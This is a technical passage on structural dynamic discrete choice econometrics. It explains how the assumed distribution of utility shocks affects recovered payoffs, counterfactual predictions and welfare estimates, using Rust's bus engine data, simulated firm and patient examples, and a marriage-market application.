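The scale of the shocks, σ, can vary from state to state even for a single decision-maker. Kuha and Mills show that such variation can reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Suppose keeping an engine is worth 2 units more than replacing it at 100,000 miles, where σ is 1, and 2.5 units more at 300,000 miles, where σ is 2. The replacement probability then rises from 12 to 22 per cent. An analyst who assumes σ = 1 throughout concludes that the advantage of keeping the engine falls from 2 to 1.25 units, when it actually rises to 2.5.

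In a dynamic model, σ(x) also affects the value of reaching state x, because it replaces σ in the log-sum formula for V(x). With the conditional values fixed, V(x) rises with σ(x) at the rate −Σ p(b|x) ln p(b|x), summed over the actions. This rate is zero when the choice is certain and 0.69 when two actions are equally likely. The gain depends on the shocks being independent across actions. A shock that hits every action equally gives the decision-maker no reason to switch, so making it larger does not raise V(x).

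Suppose a worker picks one of two training courses, A or B, this year. Next year, after either course, she chooses once between a job worth 2 and staying at home, which is worth 0. The shocks to next year's choice have scale 1 after course A and scale 2 after course B.

| | After course A | After course B |
|---|---|---|
| True scale | 1 | 2 |
| Share who take the job | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| True value of reaching this state | 2.13 | 2.63 |
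| Payoff of the job inferred with σ = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Value of reaching this state inferred with σ = 1 | 2.13 | 1.31 |

If the courses are equally pleasant, this year's shocks have scale 1 and β is 0.95, 62 per cent of workers choose course B because it leads to the more valuable state. The analyst who assumes σ = 1 everywhere thinks B leads to the worse state, so she expects only 32 per cent to choose it. To fit the data, she has to infer that B is more pleasant than A by 1.25 units. She has halved the value of the job after course B and inferred a preference for the course that workers do not have. The nested recursive logit for route choice relies on the same effect of scale on value.

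Without restrictions on the payoffs, choices identify neither σ nor σ(x). Price changes can help with σ(x) too. If the price of an engine unexpectedly rose by $1,000 for one month only, the log odds of replacement would fall by 1,000/σ(x) at every mileage, with σ(x) in dollars. If the fall were half as large for old engines as for new ones, the shocks for old engines would be twice as spread out.

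## Recovering utilities when the shock distribution is assumed or unknown

To turn choice probabilities into payoffs, a researcher needs the scale and shape of the shock distribution F, and any correlation between shocks. With Gumbel shocks, the calculation takes only a few lines, so we can see exactly where the assumption about F enters.

### From choice probabilities to payoffs

Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, showed that if F is known, the choice probabilities in a state determine the differences between its conditional values. A researcher can therefore work backwards from observed behaviour instead of solving the decision problem again for every trial set of payoffs. Let r be a reference action whose flow payoff she knows, or assumes, in every state, and set σ to 1. The log odds give

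$$v(x,a)-v(x,r)=\ln p(a\mid x)-\ln p(r\mid x)$$

F enters here for the first time. Another distribution would also give a difference in v for each set of probabilities, but the formula would not be the log odds. The next step uses the log-sum formula to get from the reference action to the ex-ante value:

$$V(x)=v(x,r)-\ln p(r\mid x)$$

The correction −ln p(r|x) is the average benefit of being free to pick something other than r. It is close to zero if the decision-maker almost always picks r. The benefit again depends on F, because F determines how good the shocks to the other actions tend to be when she picks them.

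Replacing v(x,r) by its definition turns this into one linear equation for each state:

$$V(x)=u(x,r)-\ln p(r\mid x)+\beta\sum_{x'}V(x')\,p(x'\mid x,r)$$

With β below 1 these equations have a single solution for V. This step makes no new use of F, but it spreads the corrections around, since V in one state now depends on the corrections in every state that r can lead to. Subtracting the discounted expected value then gives the payoffs of the other actions:

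$$u(x,a)=V(x)+\ln p(a\mid x)-\beta\sum_{x'}V(x')\,p(x'\mid x,a)$$

Suppose engines are either new or old. If Zurcher keeps an engine, it is old next month, and if he replaces it, the bus has a new one next month. Each month he replaces 1 per cent of new engines and 10 per cent of old ones. The discount factor is 0.9, which is low for monthly data but simplifies the arithmetic, and the researcher sets the payoff of replacing to zero in both states. Then V(new) = −ln 0.01 + 0.9V(new), so V(new) is 46.05, and V(old) = −ln 0.1 + 0.9 × 46.05 = 43.75. The last equation gives a payoff of 6.67 for keeping a new engine and 4.27 for keeping an old one. The researcher concludes that an old engine costs 2.40 units a month more to run.

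### Why fit cannot test the Gumbel assumption

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed how much a researcher has to assume for this calculation. They assume a finite number of states, additive shocks that satisfy conditional independence, and people with correct expectations. If the researcher fixes F, the discount factor and the payoffs of the reference action, exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions is compatible with the choice probabilities. Their proof covers two periods, so the researcher also has to fix the value of the reference action in the second. Fixing any of these differently gives another set of payoffs that fits just as well.

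With unrestricted payoffs, any shock distribution F whose density is positive everywhere can therefore reproduce the choice probabilities exactly. Under such an F, any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 correspond to some set of value differences. A perfect fit is no evidence for Gumbel shocks, because normal shocks would fit perfectly too.

The inferred payoffs differ with the assumed shock distribution. The table shows the payoff difference implied by a one-off choice between two options when the difference between the two shocks is logistic, as with Gumbel shocks, or normal. Both distributions have a variance of 1.

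| Probability of the better option | Payoff difference, logistic | Payoff difference, normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 2.53 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 3.81 | 3.09 |

The two columns differ by more than a change of units, because the payoff difference at a choice probability of 0.999 is 3.1 times the one at 0.9 under the logistic distribution but 2.4 times under the normal. The logistic distribution has thicker tails, so a researcher who assumes Gumbel shocks will infer stronger preferences from near-certain choices than one who assumes normal shocks.

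The same happens in the two-state example. With extreme-value shocks, the payoffs of keeping are 3.68 for a new engine and 2.35 for an old one, measured in standard deviations of the shock difference. Assuming normal shocks instead gives 3.23 and 2.18, so the extra running cost of an old engine falls from 1.32 to 1.04.

The choice of shock distribution can change predictions much more than it changes the inferred payoffs. Suppose a person picks the better of two options 99.9 per cent of the time, and a one-off payment for picking the other is then introduced, worth 2 standard deviations of the difference between the options' shocks. She would pick the other option 3.6 per cent of the time if that difference is logistic, and 13.8 per cent if it is normal.

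Like the shock distribution F, the discount factor β cannot be recovered from choices alone. Magnac and Thesmar cite a proof by Manski that a model in which people ignore the future can fit as well as any model of this kind. In the two-state example, Zurcher would make the same choices if β were 0 and his payoffs were 4.60 for keeping a new engine and 2.20 for keeping an old one. Rust's argument that Zurcher was forward-looking therefore depended on the restrictions Rust placed on the cost function. Magnac and Thesmar show that a researcher who knows F can learn β if two states have different implications for the future but some action has the same current advantage over the reference action in both. Knowing that the problem ends at a certain date, or that one action is irreversible, is not enough to recover β.

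### Payoffs that leave every choice unchanged

In a static model, setting the utility of one option to zero is a harmless normalisation, because only differences in utility matter. In a dynamic model, setting the reference payoff to zero in every state is a real assumption. Take any function h(x) of the state and define new flow payoffs as

$$\tilde u(x,a)=u(x,a)+\beta\sum_{x'}h(x')\,p(x'\mid x,a)-h(x)$$

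If the new ex-ante value is V(x) − h(x), the new conditional value is

$$\tilde v(x,a)=\tilde u(x,a)+\beta\sum_{x'}[V(x')-h(x')]\,p(x'\mid x,a)=v(x,a)-h(x)$$

The terms in h(x′) cancel, so the value of every action in state x falls by the same amount. The expected maximum also falls by that amount, which confirms the guess about the ex-ante value. Choices therefore stay the same under any distribution of the shocks.

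It is as if Zurcher paid a fee of h(x) at the start of each month and was immediately refunded the present value of next month's expected fee. The refunds cancel all future fees, and he can't avoid this month's. Both h and the reference payoff have one free number per state, and any change in the reference payoffs corresponds to exactly one h.

In the two-state example, h(new) = 0 and h(old) = −2.40 turn the first column of payoffs below into the second. The last three rows show how often Zurcher replaces an old engine.

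| | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of keeping a new engine | 6.67 | 4.51 |
| Payoff of keeping an old engine | 4.27 | 4.51 |
| Payoff of replacing a new engine | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff of replacing an old engine | 0 | 2.40 |
| Old engines replaced each month, in the data | 10% | 10% |
| Predicted, with a permanent subsidy of 1 unit per replacement | 21% | 21% |
| Predicted, if a new engine that Zurcher keeps has an even chance of staying new | 29% | 9.5% |

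The first researcher assumes that replacement costs the same whether the engine is old or new, and concludes that old engines are expensive to run. The second assumes that running costs do not depend on age, and concludes that replacing an old engine is cheaper than replacing a new one, perhaps because scrapping an engine that still runs well takes extra paperwork. Zurcher's choices cannot show which assumption is right.

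The two make the same prediction for the subsidy but not for the more durable engines. The first predicts that Zurcher will replace old engines much more often, since a new engine now saves running costs for longer. With no running costs to save, the second predicts no such increase.

Rust avoided the ambiguity by assuming that replacing an engine costs the same at every mileage. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues point out in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (2021) that this assumption could be wrong if the cost is net of the old engine's resale value, which may depend on its mileage.

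### Which counterfactuals survive

This ambiguity does not affect a counterfactual if all the payoffs that fit the data give the same prediction. Kalouptsidi and colleagues work out when this happens, taking F and β as known. They start from the fact that choices reveal the difference between the expected discounted payoff of always keeping an engine and that of always replacing it. Adding h lowers both totals by h(x), so the difference stays the same. The ambiguity therefore does not affect counterfactual behaviour that depends on the original payoffs only through this difference.

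The main safe case is a change in payoffs by amounts the researcher knows before estimation, such as a tuition grant of a fixed size in units of utility. Aguirregabiria showed this in 2010 for choices between two actions with a finite horizon, and others extended it to infinite horizons and more actions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the only other changes in payoffs that are safe for every possible transition process are changes in their overall level or scale. For any other change, the researcher has to check a condition on the transition probabilities, which she can estimate.

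That condition is often hard to meet. A percentage change in payoffs doesn't meet it unless the percentage is the same for every action in a state, and even then it usually doesn't in a dynamic model. Giving one group another group's payoffs for a single action, such as the cost of entering a market, doesn't meet it either. Swapping the payoffs of all actions does, if the two groups face the same transition probabilities. Changes to the transition probabilities, as with the more durable engines, meet the condition only in special cases.

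Removing an action is safe as long as the transitions for the remaining actions do not change. Adding one is safe if its payoff and transitions are suitable combinations of existing ones. A second supplier of the same engine at the same price meets this condition. But the researcher still has to specify how the new action's shock is related to the old ones, because this cannot be inferred from choices from the old menu.

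The resulting errors can be large. Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulate a firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market. It pays a cost to enter and a fixed cost to stay, and receives a scrap value when it leaves. Researchers usually set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero, because data on them are rare. The table compares the true model with the models estimated under each restriction. The entry probabilities and the gain in value are for a firm outside the market when demand is low.

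| | True model | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Probability of entry, no subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Probability of entry, subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Probability of entry, subsidy of 10% of the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Gain in the firm's value from the 10% subsidy | 5.5 | −0.3 | 89.8 |

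In the true model the entry cost is 9, so a 10 per cent subsidy and a subsidy of 0.9 are identical. Setting the scrap value to zero makes the estimated entry cost negative, because a firm that gets nothing for leaving needs some other reason to enter. A 10 per cent subsidy then becomes a small tax. Setting the fixed cost to zero makes staying too profitable, so the estimated scrap value and entry cost must both be huge to explain why firms ever leave and why they don't all enter.

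Rust's demand curve for engines shows that the reliability of a prediction can depend on how the counterfactual is described. The prediction is reliable if the price of an engine rises by a stated number of units of utility, but not if the whole replacement cost rises by 10 per cent, perhaps because it is mostly wages, and that cost may vary with mileage in an unknown way.

Restricting the form of payoffs can make some counterfactuals identifiable. Many applied models split the payoff into a part that depends on market conditions, such as profits at current prices, and a part that depends on the decision-maker's own past choices, such as switching costs. With enough variation in market conditions, the data identify how payoffs respond to those conditions but not the level of the switching costs. If the split is correct, this is enough to predict behavior under more volatile demand, even though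 counterfactuals that change transition probabilities are generally not identified.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues test such a model on American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier study had set switching costs to zero for owners who do not plant. Kalouptsidi and colleagues use land resale prices as a direct measure of the value function and reject that restriction. They estimate that taking land out of crops costs about $2,380 an acre in the first year. The model predicts the same long-run response of planting to crop returns with or without the restriction, but the two versions predict responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, which resembles a fertiliser tax. The test assumes that resale prices reflect what land is worth to its owner.

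Welfare is harder to identify than behaviour, so a researcher may correctly predict what people will do after a change without knowing how much better off they will be. She can know both when payoffs change by a stated amount, but she cannot know the welfare effect when they change by a percentage, even in the rare cases where she can predict behaviour.

When a counterfactual prediction differs across the payoffs that fit the data, the data may still limit its range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, calculate the highest and lowest values of an outcome, such as average welfare, over all those payoffs. An earlier version, *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, shows that when the outcome is a single number, its possible values form an interval between these two. Mild restrictions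 on the payoffs narrow the interval. In the two-state example, a researcher might assume only that old engines cost at least as much to run as new ones and that replacing an old engine costs no more than replacing a new one. The two columns of payoffs in the table are then the extreme cases, and the effect of more durable engines lies between their predictions of 9.5 and 29 per cent.

None of this removes the dependence on F. Even with the payment's size specified as worth 2 standard deviations, its predicted effect still ranged from 3.6 to 13.8 per cent.

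### What makes the shock distribution learnable

Fit provides evidence about F only once the researcher restricts the payoffs. Suppose Zurcher keeps 90 per cent of worn engines at the usual price, 99 per cent in a month with a surcharge of $1,000, and 99.9 per cent in a month with a surcharge of $2,000. If utility is linear in money and the surcharges don't help predict future prices, each $1,000 must add the same amount to the advantage of keeping an engine. Under the logistic distribution, the advantage rises by nearly equal amounts, 1.32 and then 1.27. Under the normal distribution, it rises by 1.04 and then 0.76. These choices therefore fit Gumbel shocks better than normal ones. But if the researcher lets utility be any increasing function of money, both distributions fit perfectly again.

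The test needs at least three choice probabilities, because two determine only the location and scale of F. Even with three, it needs a lot of data. Given the first two probabilities, equal steps imply that Zurcher replaces 0.09 per cent of engines at the higher surcharge if the shock differences are logistic and 0.04 per cent if they are normal. The researcher would have to distinguish nine replacements from four in 10,000 bus-months, and Rust's full data set has only about 16,000.

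Rust's own model restricts payoffs by assuming that running costs rise linearly with mileage and that the replacement cost is constant. Its fit is therefore some evidence about F, but only jointly with the cost function. A researcher could not tell from a poor fit whether F or the cost function was wrong.

Restricting payoffs does not completely identify F when the observed state takes a finite number of values. The data then contain a finite number of choice probabilities, and F can take any shape between the points these determine. Magnac and Thesmar note that parametric restrictions on utility cannot identify F for this reason. Norets and Tang (2014) characterise the identified set for two actions, and Norets (2011), in *Semiparametric Identification of Dynamic Multinomial Choice Models*, does so for more than two.

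A continuous state variable can help researchers recover payoffs when the shock distribution is unknown. *Semiparametric Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Buchholz, Shum and Xu, 2018) studies choices between two actions when payoffs are linear in known functions of the state and the researcher knows the discount factor. The person takes an action if the difference between the two shocks is below a cutoff. If she takes it with probability p, the cutoff must be the p-quantile of that difference, the value it falls below with probability p. The benefit of being able to choose later is an average over the same quantiles. Buchholz and colleagues can therefore rewrite the condition for optimal choice as an equation in which the quantiles are the only unknown function, and solve for them in terms of the payoff coefficients. They then recover the coefficients with methods for static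 choices.

This argument requires the shocks to be independent over time and have the same distribution in every state. If their spread varied with mileage, a change in choice probabilities could come from F as well as from payoffs. The choice probabilities must vary continuously over an interval, or the gaps reappear. At least one variable must also vary continuously when the others are held fixed, which rules out a model like Rust's in which mileage is the only state variable, even if its square enters as well. Finally, there must be a limit on how strongly current choices affect future choice probabilities, which ensures that the equation has only one solution. The researcher can test this last condition.

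Even then, the method recovers F only over the range of choice probabilities in the data, and only up to location and scale. Rust's estimated replacement probability for the 1975 buses never rises much above 7 per cent, so continuous data with the same range would reveal only one tail of the distribution. The earlier prediction that a 20 per cent discount would raise replacement from 7 to 36 per cent depends on the part of F outside that range, which Zurcher's behaviour does not reveal.

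In simulations with true payoff coefficients of −1 and −2, Buchholz and colleagues obtain average estimates of −1.02 and −1.95 from 1,000 observations, with standard deviations of 0.36 and 0.22. With 4,000 observations, the standard deviations fall to 0.23 and 0.12. These results are encouraging, but the test is fairly easy because the simulated shocks are Gumbel and the estimates use the true overall scale of the coefficients.

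Another way to learn F is to use excluded variables. Le-Yu Chen (2017) uses state variables that affect current utility but not, as Buchholz and colleagues put it, people's beliefs about future utilities. The one-month surcharge, for example, changes the current payoff of replacing an engine but not the value of the future, so any change in behaviour reflects the payoff change and F. If the surcharge varies over a continuous range and the form of its effect on utility is known, the share of engines replaced at each surcharge traces out the distribution of the shock difference.

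If a surcharge this month makes one next month more likely, Zurcher has a reason to replace engines now, and his response reflects both F and his expectations about prices. If the supplier adds the surcharge when the service bays are full, the surcharge is correlated with the shocks, and the curve the researcher traces is no longer F. If surcharges come in only a few sizes, the researcher learns F at only a few points.

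## Measured sensitivity of estimates and counterfactuals to the shock distribution

When the observed states are finite, fit cannot fully determine the shock distribution F, so a researcher has to ask how much her results change across the distributions that the data don't rule out. The studies that have measured this seem to disagree. In one, replacing the Gumbel distribution with an unknown F barely changes most predictions. In another, a distortion of the distribution too small to see in a graph can overturn a published finding. Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate predictions of behaviour from estimates of payoffs and welfare.

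### The bus model with an unknown shock distribution

Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, re-examine Rust's bus model without assuming any formula for the shock distribution F. They still assume additive separability, conditional independence and shocks independent of mileage. They also fix the discount factor and, in most exercises, assume that running costs rise linearly with mileage.

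With two actions, only the difference between the shocks matters. Let s be the shock to keeping an engine minus the shock to replacing it. In mileage bin k, Zurcher replaces the engine when s is below the cut-off d_k, the conditional value of replacing minus that of keeping. The replacement probability p_k is the probability under F that s is below d_k.

F can take infinitely many shapes, but only two numbers per mileage bin affect Zurcher's decisions. One is the cut-off. The other is

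$$e_k=\int_{d_k}^{\infty}s\,dF(s),$$

the part of the mean of s that comes from values above the cut-off, which determines how much he gains from seeing the shocks before he chooses. If we number the bins so that p₁ > p₂ > …, the average value of s between two neighbouring cut-offs must lie between them:

$$d_{i+1}<\frac{e_{i+1}-e_i}{p_i-p_{i+1}}<d_i$$

Norets and Tang prove that some F exists exactly when the numbers satisfy these inequalities and a similar one at each end. Given the choice probabilities, the Bellman equation is linear in the costs, the d's and the e's. A given pair of costs is therefore compatible with some F if a list of linear equations and inequalities has a solution. Checking this is a standard linear programming problem, which took about a second on their computer. They repeat the check over a grid of costs to map the identified set. To fix the units, they set e at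 the median of F to ln 2, its value under the logistic distribution.

They first apply this to choice probabilities from a model with known costs and Gumbel shocks. The costs are Rust's estimates for the 1975 buses, except that the replacement cost is 5 units lower, so that some engines are replaced early. Cost parameters five times as large as the true ones reproduce these probabilities exactly and are in the identified set. Without the assumption that running costs are linear, so are payoffs more than a thousand times too large, which also reproduce the probabilities exactly.

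The extreme values come from the tail of F. In this model, a new engine is replaced with probability of about 1 in 10,000. Under the logistic distribution, that puts the cut-off at −9.2. If F is free, the cut-off can be on the order of −10,000, because a 1-in-10,000 chance of a shock that large adds only about 1 unit to the mean.

Norets and Tang also try intermediate cases, in which each cut-off must stay within a band around its logistic value. The narrowest band, which allows deviations of about 0.45 units near the centre of the distribution and more in the tails, considerably shrinks the identified set for the costs. It also rules out discount factors below 0.52, whereas every discount factor between 0 and 1 is compatible with the choice probabilities when F is free. Rust's evidence that Zurcher looked ahead thus depends on the shock distribution as well as on the cost function.

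For the real 1975 buses, the 90 per cent confidence set for the two costs is far larger than one would expect from Rust's standard error of 1.58 for the replacement cost.

### Why most replacement probabilities hardly moved

In the same study, Norets and Tang find much less sensitivity in a counterfactual. They change the mileage process so that buses average about 2,500 miles a month instead of 3,100, and leave the payoffs unchanged. They then compute every set of replacement probabilities that some F and some linear costs could produce. The range is narrow in most of the 90 mileage bins and wide mainly from bin 85 up, where engines have more than 420,000 miles.

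For a new engine, the prediction does not depend on F. Keeping a new engine and replacing it lead to the same distribution of mileage next month, so the expected future values cancel when the two choices are compared. A change in how fast buses accumulate miles therefore changes neither the cut-off nor the replacement probability.

At other mileages, the future matters, but errors in F and errors in the payoffs largely offset each other. Suppose the new routes make an engine with 200,000 miles as attractive to replace as one with 220,000 miles is now. The new replacement probability at 200,000 miles then equals the current probability at 220,000, whatever the shape of F. A researcher who assumes the wrong F will measure the advantage of replacement on a distorted scale at both mileages, but she may still correctly match 200,000 miles on the new routes to 220,000 now.

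This reasoning fails when the new probability lies outside the range of current ones. In this example, the new routes raise the replacement probability at every mileage above zero. At the highest mileages, the predicted probability therefore probably exceeds the largest one in the data, and no observed choice restricts F there.

With a realistic amount of data, sampling error can matter more than the choice of F. Norets and Tang simulate 5,000 buses and follow each one until its first replacement. Few engines reach high mileage, so the estimates there are imprecise regardless of F. In most mileage bins, the extra uncertainty from not knowing F is small by comparison. The estimation is slow. At their reported speed of 38 seconds per 100 draws, 3 million draws take about 13 days.

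Their counterfactual was also a favourable case, with two actions, a moderate change in mileage and no change in payoffs. A subsidy of a fixed dollar amount would be harder to evaluate, because the researcher would have to compare it with the spread of F.

### Mixtures of Gumbel distributions

Norets and Shimizu take a different approach that also works with more than two actions. Their mixtures of Gumbel distributions keep closed forms because the logit formula holds within each component. Suppose that in any period, with probability w_j, the shocks come from Gumbel distributions with a common scale σ_j and centres μ_j(a). The choice probability is then a weighted average of logit formulas,

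$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_j w_j\,\frac{\exp\{[v(x,a)+\mu_j(a)]/\sigma_j\}}{\sum_b\exp\{[v(x,b)+\mu_j(b)]/\sigma_j\}},$$

and the ex-ante value is the corresponding average of log-sums. The researcher can estimate the number of components along with everything else.

A mixture of shock distributions can resemble the logit in the data and differ from it elsewhere. Suppose there are two actions, and the shocks have scale 0.5 in 90 per cent of months and scale 3 in the other 10 per cent. An action that is 4 units worse than the other is chosen with probability 2.1 per cent, close to the 1.8 per cent of a logit with σ = 1. If the gap widens to 8 units, the probability is 0.65 per cent under the mixture and 0.03 per cent under the logit. A researcher who has only seen gaps of about 4 units could not tell the two apart, and if she chose the wrong one, her predicted probability under a policy that doubled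 the gap would be off by a factor of 19.

Norets and Shimizu test their method on a simulated model of medical care in which the shocks are not Gumbel. They observe 100 simulated people for eight periods and predict the number of doctor visits under a counterfactual.

| | Estimated visits | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2.31 | |
| Dynamic logit | 1.70 | 1.46 to 1.94 |
| Gumbel mixture, identified set | | 1.10 to 3.99 |

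The dynamic logit underestimates the number of visits by 26 per cent, and its interval excludes the true number. Because the interval is narrow, a researcher would have no warning of the error. The mixture's interval includes the true number but is six times as wide. Some of that width comes from the small sample of 800 decisions, and we can't tell from this example how much would remain with more data. I put more weight on the logit's false precision than on the exact size of its error, which depends on the shocks that Norets and Shimizu chose to simulate.

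### Neighbourhoods around the Gumbel distribution

Between assuming Gumbel shocks and assuming nothing about F, a researcher can ask how wrong the Gumbel assumption would have to be to change her conclusion. Christensen and Connault (2023), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, develop a method for this. They start from the Gumbel distribution and reweight it, making some combinations of shocks more likely and others less likely. A divergence measures the total amount of reweighting:

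$$D=E_{\text{Gumbel}}[\phi(m(\varepsilon))]\le\delta$$

Here m(ε) is the new density divided by the Gumbel density, and φ is a penalty that is zero at m = 1 and rises as m moves away from 1. A neighbourhood of size δ contains all distributions with a divergence of at most δ. Christensen and Connault mainly use a penalty that follows the Kullback–Leibler form, φ(m) = m ln m − m + 1, for m up to about 2.7 and is quadratic above that, because the Kullback–Leibler version does not work with tails as thick as the Gumbel's. The size of a neighbourhood does not depend on the units of utility.

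A value such as δ = 0.01 means little by itself. The first two columns of figures below show how much a reweighting of each size could raise the probability of a single event. The last column comes from an application to marriage, discussed below, in which the original shocks are independent. It gives the strongest correlation between shocks that Christensen and Connault found under the distributions that change the result most, averaged over cohorts.

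| δ | A 10% event can rise to | A 0.01% event can rise to | Strongest correlation in the marriage application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.5% | 0.23% | −0.02 |
| 0.1 | 26% | 0.74% | −0.07 |
| 1 | 66% | 2.3% | −0.25 |
| 10 | 100% | 7.4% | −0.50 |

Even within the smallest neighbourhood, a very rare event can become 23 times as likely. This matters for the bus data, where engine replacement is always rare.

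For each trial set of payoffs, the method searches the neighbourhood for the F that makes the counterfactual as large or as small as possible. F must still reproduce the observed choice probabilities, and values must satisfy the Bellman equation both before and after the policy change. Although F has infinitely many dimensions, this search is equivalent to a convex problem with one unknown for each condition and two more, however large δ is. An outer search then varies the payoffs. If the original distribution gives positive density to all possible shocks, as the Gumbel does, then under some technical conditions the bounds approach those obtained without restricting F to a neighbourhood as δ grows.

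The method can therefore handle welfare and choices among many actions, while the linear programming approach covers neither. In a replication of Norets and Tang's bus example, solving the inner problem took about 0.2 seconds when the Bellman equations were moved to the outer search, and at least 20 times as long when they stayed in the inner problem.

### The welfare effect of cheaper maintenance

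Christensen and Connault use Rust's data to estimate how much a 10 per cent cut in maintenance costs would be worth. With Gumbel shocks, the gain is about 73. With δ = 0.01, it can range from 44.6 to 105.4. With δ = 1, the upper bound is 160.5, or about 220 per cent of the Gumbel figure. These numbers come from a 2021 working version, so they are provisional.

They are at least the right size. If engines average about 160,000 miles, Rust's estimates imply that they cost about 0.07 units a month more to run than a new engine. Saving a tenth of that every month forever is worth roughly 70 units at his discount factor of 0.9999.

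The same calculation suggests why the bounds are so wide. The value of a small cut in running costs is the saving per mile multiplied by the discounted mileage on the engines. The choice probabilities and the odometer records determine the mileage. The saving per mile is a tenth of the inferred running cost, which is one of the parameters that Norets and Tang found so sensitive to F. A 40 per cent error in the inferred running cost therefore causes an error of about 40 per cent in the estimated welfare gain, even if the researcher predicts every replacement correctly.

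An example shows how a distribution that is almost Gumbel can change the inferred cost by that much. Suppose Zurcher replaces 1 per cent of engines at some mileage. Under the logistic distribution, keeping the engine must then be better by 4.6 units. Suppose instead that shock differences beyond 6 units in favour of replacement are four times as likely, with a total probability of 1 per cent rather than 0.25, and that the rest of the distribution is scaled down slightly. The inferred advantage of keeping rises to 6 units, or by 31 per cent (less a shift of about 0.05 to bring the mean back to zero). The divergence is only 0.007, and hardly anyone would notice the difference on a graph of cumulative probabilities, where the new curve is never more than 0.8 percentage points from the logistic one.

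All the replacement probabilities in the bus data are below about 7 per cent, so every inferred cost depends on the thin tail of the shock distribution. A divergence averages the reweighting over the whole distribution, including the large central part that does not affect these choices.

The bounds also widen quickly near the Gumbel distribution. Christensen and Connault show in the published supplement that for small δ the width grows with the square root of δ. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 would therefore still leave about a tenth of the width. The rule doesn't work for large neighbourhoods. Extrapolating from δ = 0.01 to δ = 1 would put the upper bound near 400 instead of 160.5, and the lower bound below zero, which makes no sense for a cut in costs.

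The choice of penalty matters less than the choice of δ. In the supplement, bounds from a purely quadratic penalty were between 4 per cent narrower and 1 per cent wider. A much harsher penalty on large ratios made them 10 to 30 per cent narrower for δ up to 1. The choice probabilities in this exercise come from the fitted dynamic logit, so the bounds cover the distributions that could reproduce its probabilities and would not reflect any evidence against Gumbel shocks in the raw replacement records.

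### A marriage-market result that small distortions overturn

The marriage application uses a static model, but it involves welfare and a larger set of actions. In 2017, Chiappori, Salanié and Weiss estimated how much American women gain in the marriage market from more education. In their model, a woman compares staying single with marrying a man from one of five education groups, and each option has an independent Gumbel shock. The gain from a degree is the expected value of the best option for graduates minus that for women with some college. For white women, they found that this gain rose from significantly negative for those born in the early 1940s to significantly positive for those born in the late 1960s.

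With δ = 0.01, Christensen and Connault find that the estimated bounds include zero for every birth year, so without further assumptions a researcher can no longer say whether the gain changed sign. Under the distributions that produce the bounds, the differences between shocks are nearly indistinguishable from logistic at δ = 0.01 and 0.1, and still close to it at δ = 1. The curves have visible kinks only at δ = 10.

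Christensen and Connault trace most of the sensitivity to the estimation of payoffs. When they hold the payoffs at their original estimates and vary only F, the bounds at δ = 10 are about as narrow as those at δ = 0.01 when both can vary. In this model, each F has its own set of payoffs that fits the marriage data exactly. A slight change in F therefore changes the payoffs, and most of the change in welfare comes from them. A researcher who checks robustness by changing F in the simulation but keeping the payoffs estimated with Gumbel shocks will miss most of the sensitivity.

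### Predictions within and beyond the observed range

In an early version of the same work, Christensen and Connault warned that counterfactual choice probabilities could be especially sensitive to F, because they often concern tail events that the data do not contain. Norets and Tang's narrow ranges are consistent with this, because their new mileage process keeps most replacement probabilities between the lowest and highest observed in the data. In the few bins where the probabilities probably fall outside that span, the ranges are wide, as the warning implies.

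A researcher can check this first by seeing whether the data contain choice probabilities similar to those the model predicts after the policy change, in states where the same F applies. If Zurcher currently replaces between 0.01 and 7 per cent of engines a month, a predicted rise from 2 to 4 per cent is fairly safe. The prediction for the 20 per cent discount considered earlier is not, because the replacement rate jumps to 36 per cent, well outside that range.

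The check is less reassuring with more than two actions, because F is then a joint distribution of several shocks. Two such distributions can imply the same choices from the current menu but different choices if one option were removed.

Payoff and welfare estimates can be sensitive to the shock distribution even when the counterfactual stays within the observed range. The welfare gain from cheaper maintenance varied by about 40 per cent in either direction at δ = 0.01, although the policy is modest and every F in the neighbourhood reproduces the same current choices. Welfare depends on both the size of the shocks and how often they change a decision, and choices reveal much less about their size. Chen's study of car buyers, which varied the persistence of the unobserved variable instead, similarly found that the estimated benefits of a subsidy were more sensitive than responses to price.

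The evidence is still narrow, consisting mainly of one set of bus records, simulations based on it, a simulated group of patients and one marriage market. The bus data are also unusual because one action is so rare. In a model where people choose each action between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, the inferred payoffs would depend on the centre of F, where the logistic and normal distributions nearly coincide.

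### Are the worst cases plausible?

The bounds describe the worst case, and the shock distributions that produce it may be implausible. Some of Norets and Tang's extreme payoffs need shocks of thousands of units, in a model where an engine costs about five. A shortage of spare parts, for example, would not be as costly as a thousand engines. A researcher can reasonably dismiss such shocks, along with the payoffs that depend on them, which are a thousand times too large.

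The objection is much weaker for δ = 0.01. The distributions in that neighbourhood are so close to the Gumbel that calling them implausible would require more precise knowledge of Zurcher's shocks than anyone has. But a small divergence does not make a distribution likely. The method does not assign probabilities to these distributions, so 44.6 and 105.4 are limits, and the truth may well lie much closer to 73. A researcher who wants probabilities has to supply a prior over distributions, as Norets and Shimizu do for their mixtures.

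Between these extremes, researchers can add restrictions they are willing to defend. Norets and Tang's bands around the logistic quantiles are one example. With Christensen and Connault's method, researchers can also fix the variance of the shocks, limit how much probability F puts in any short interval, or require symmetry.

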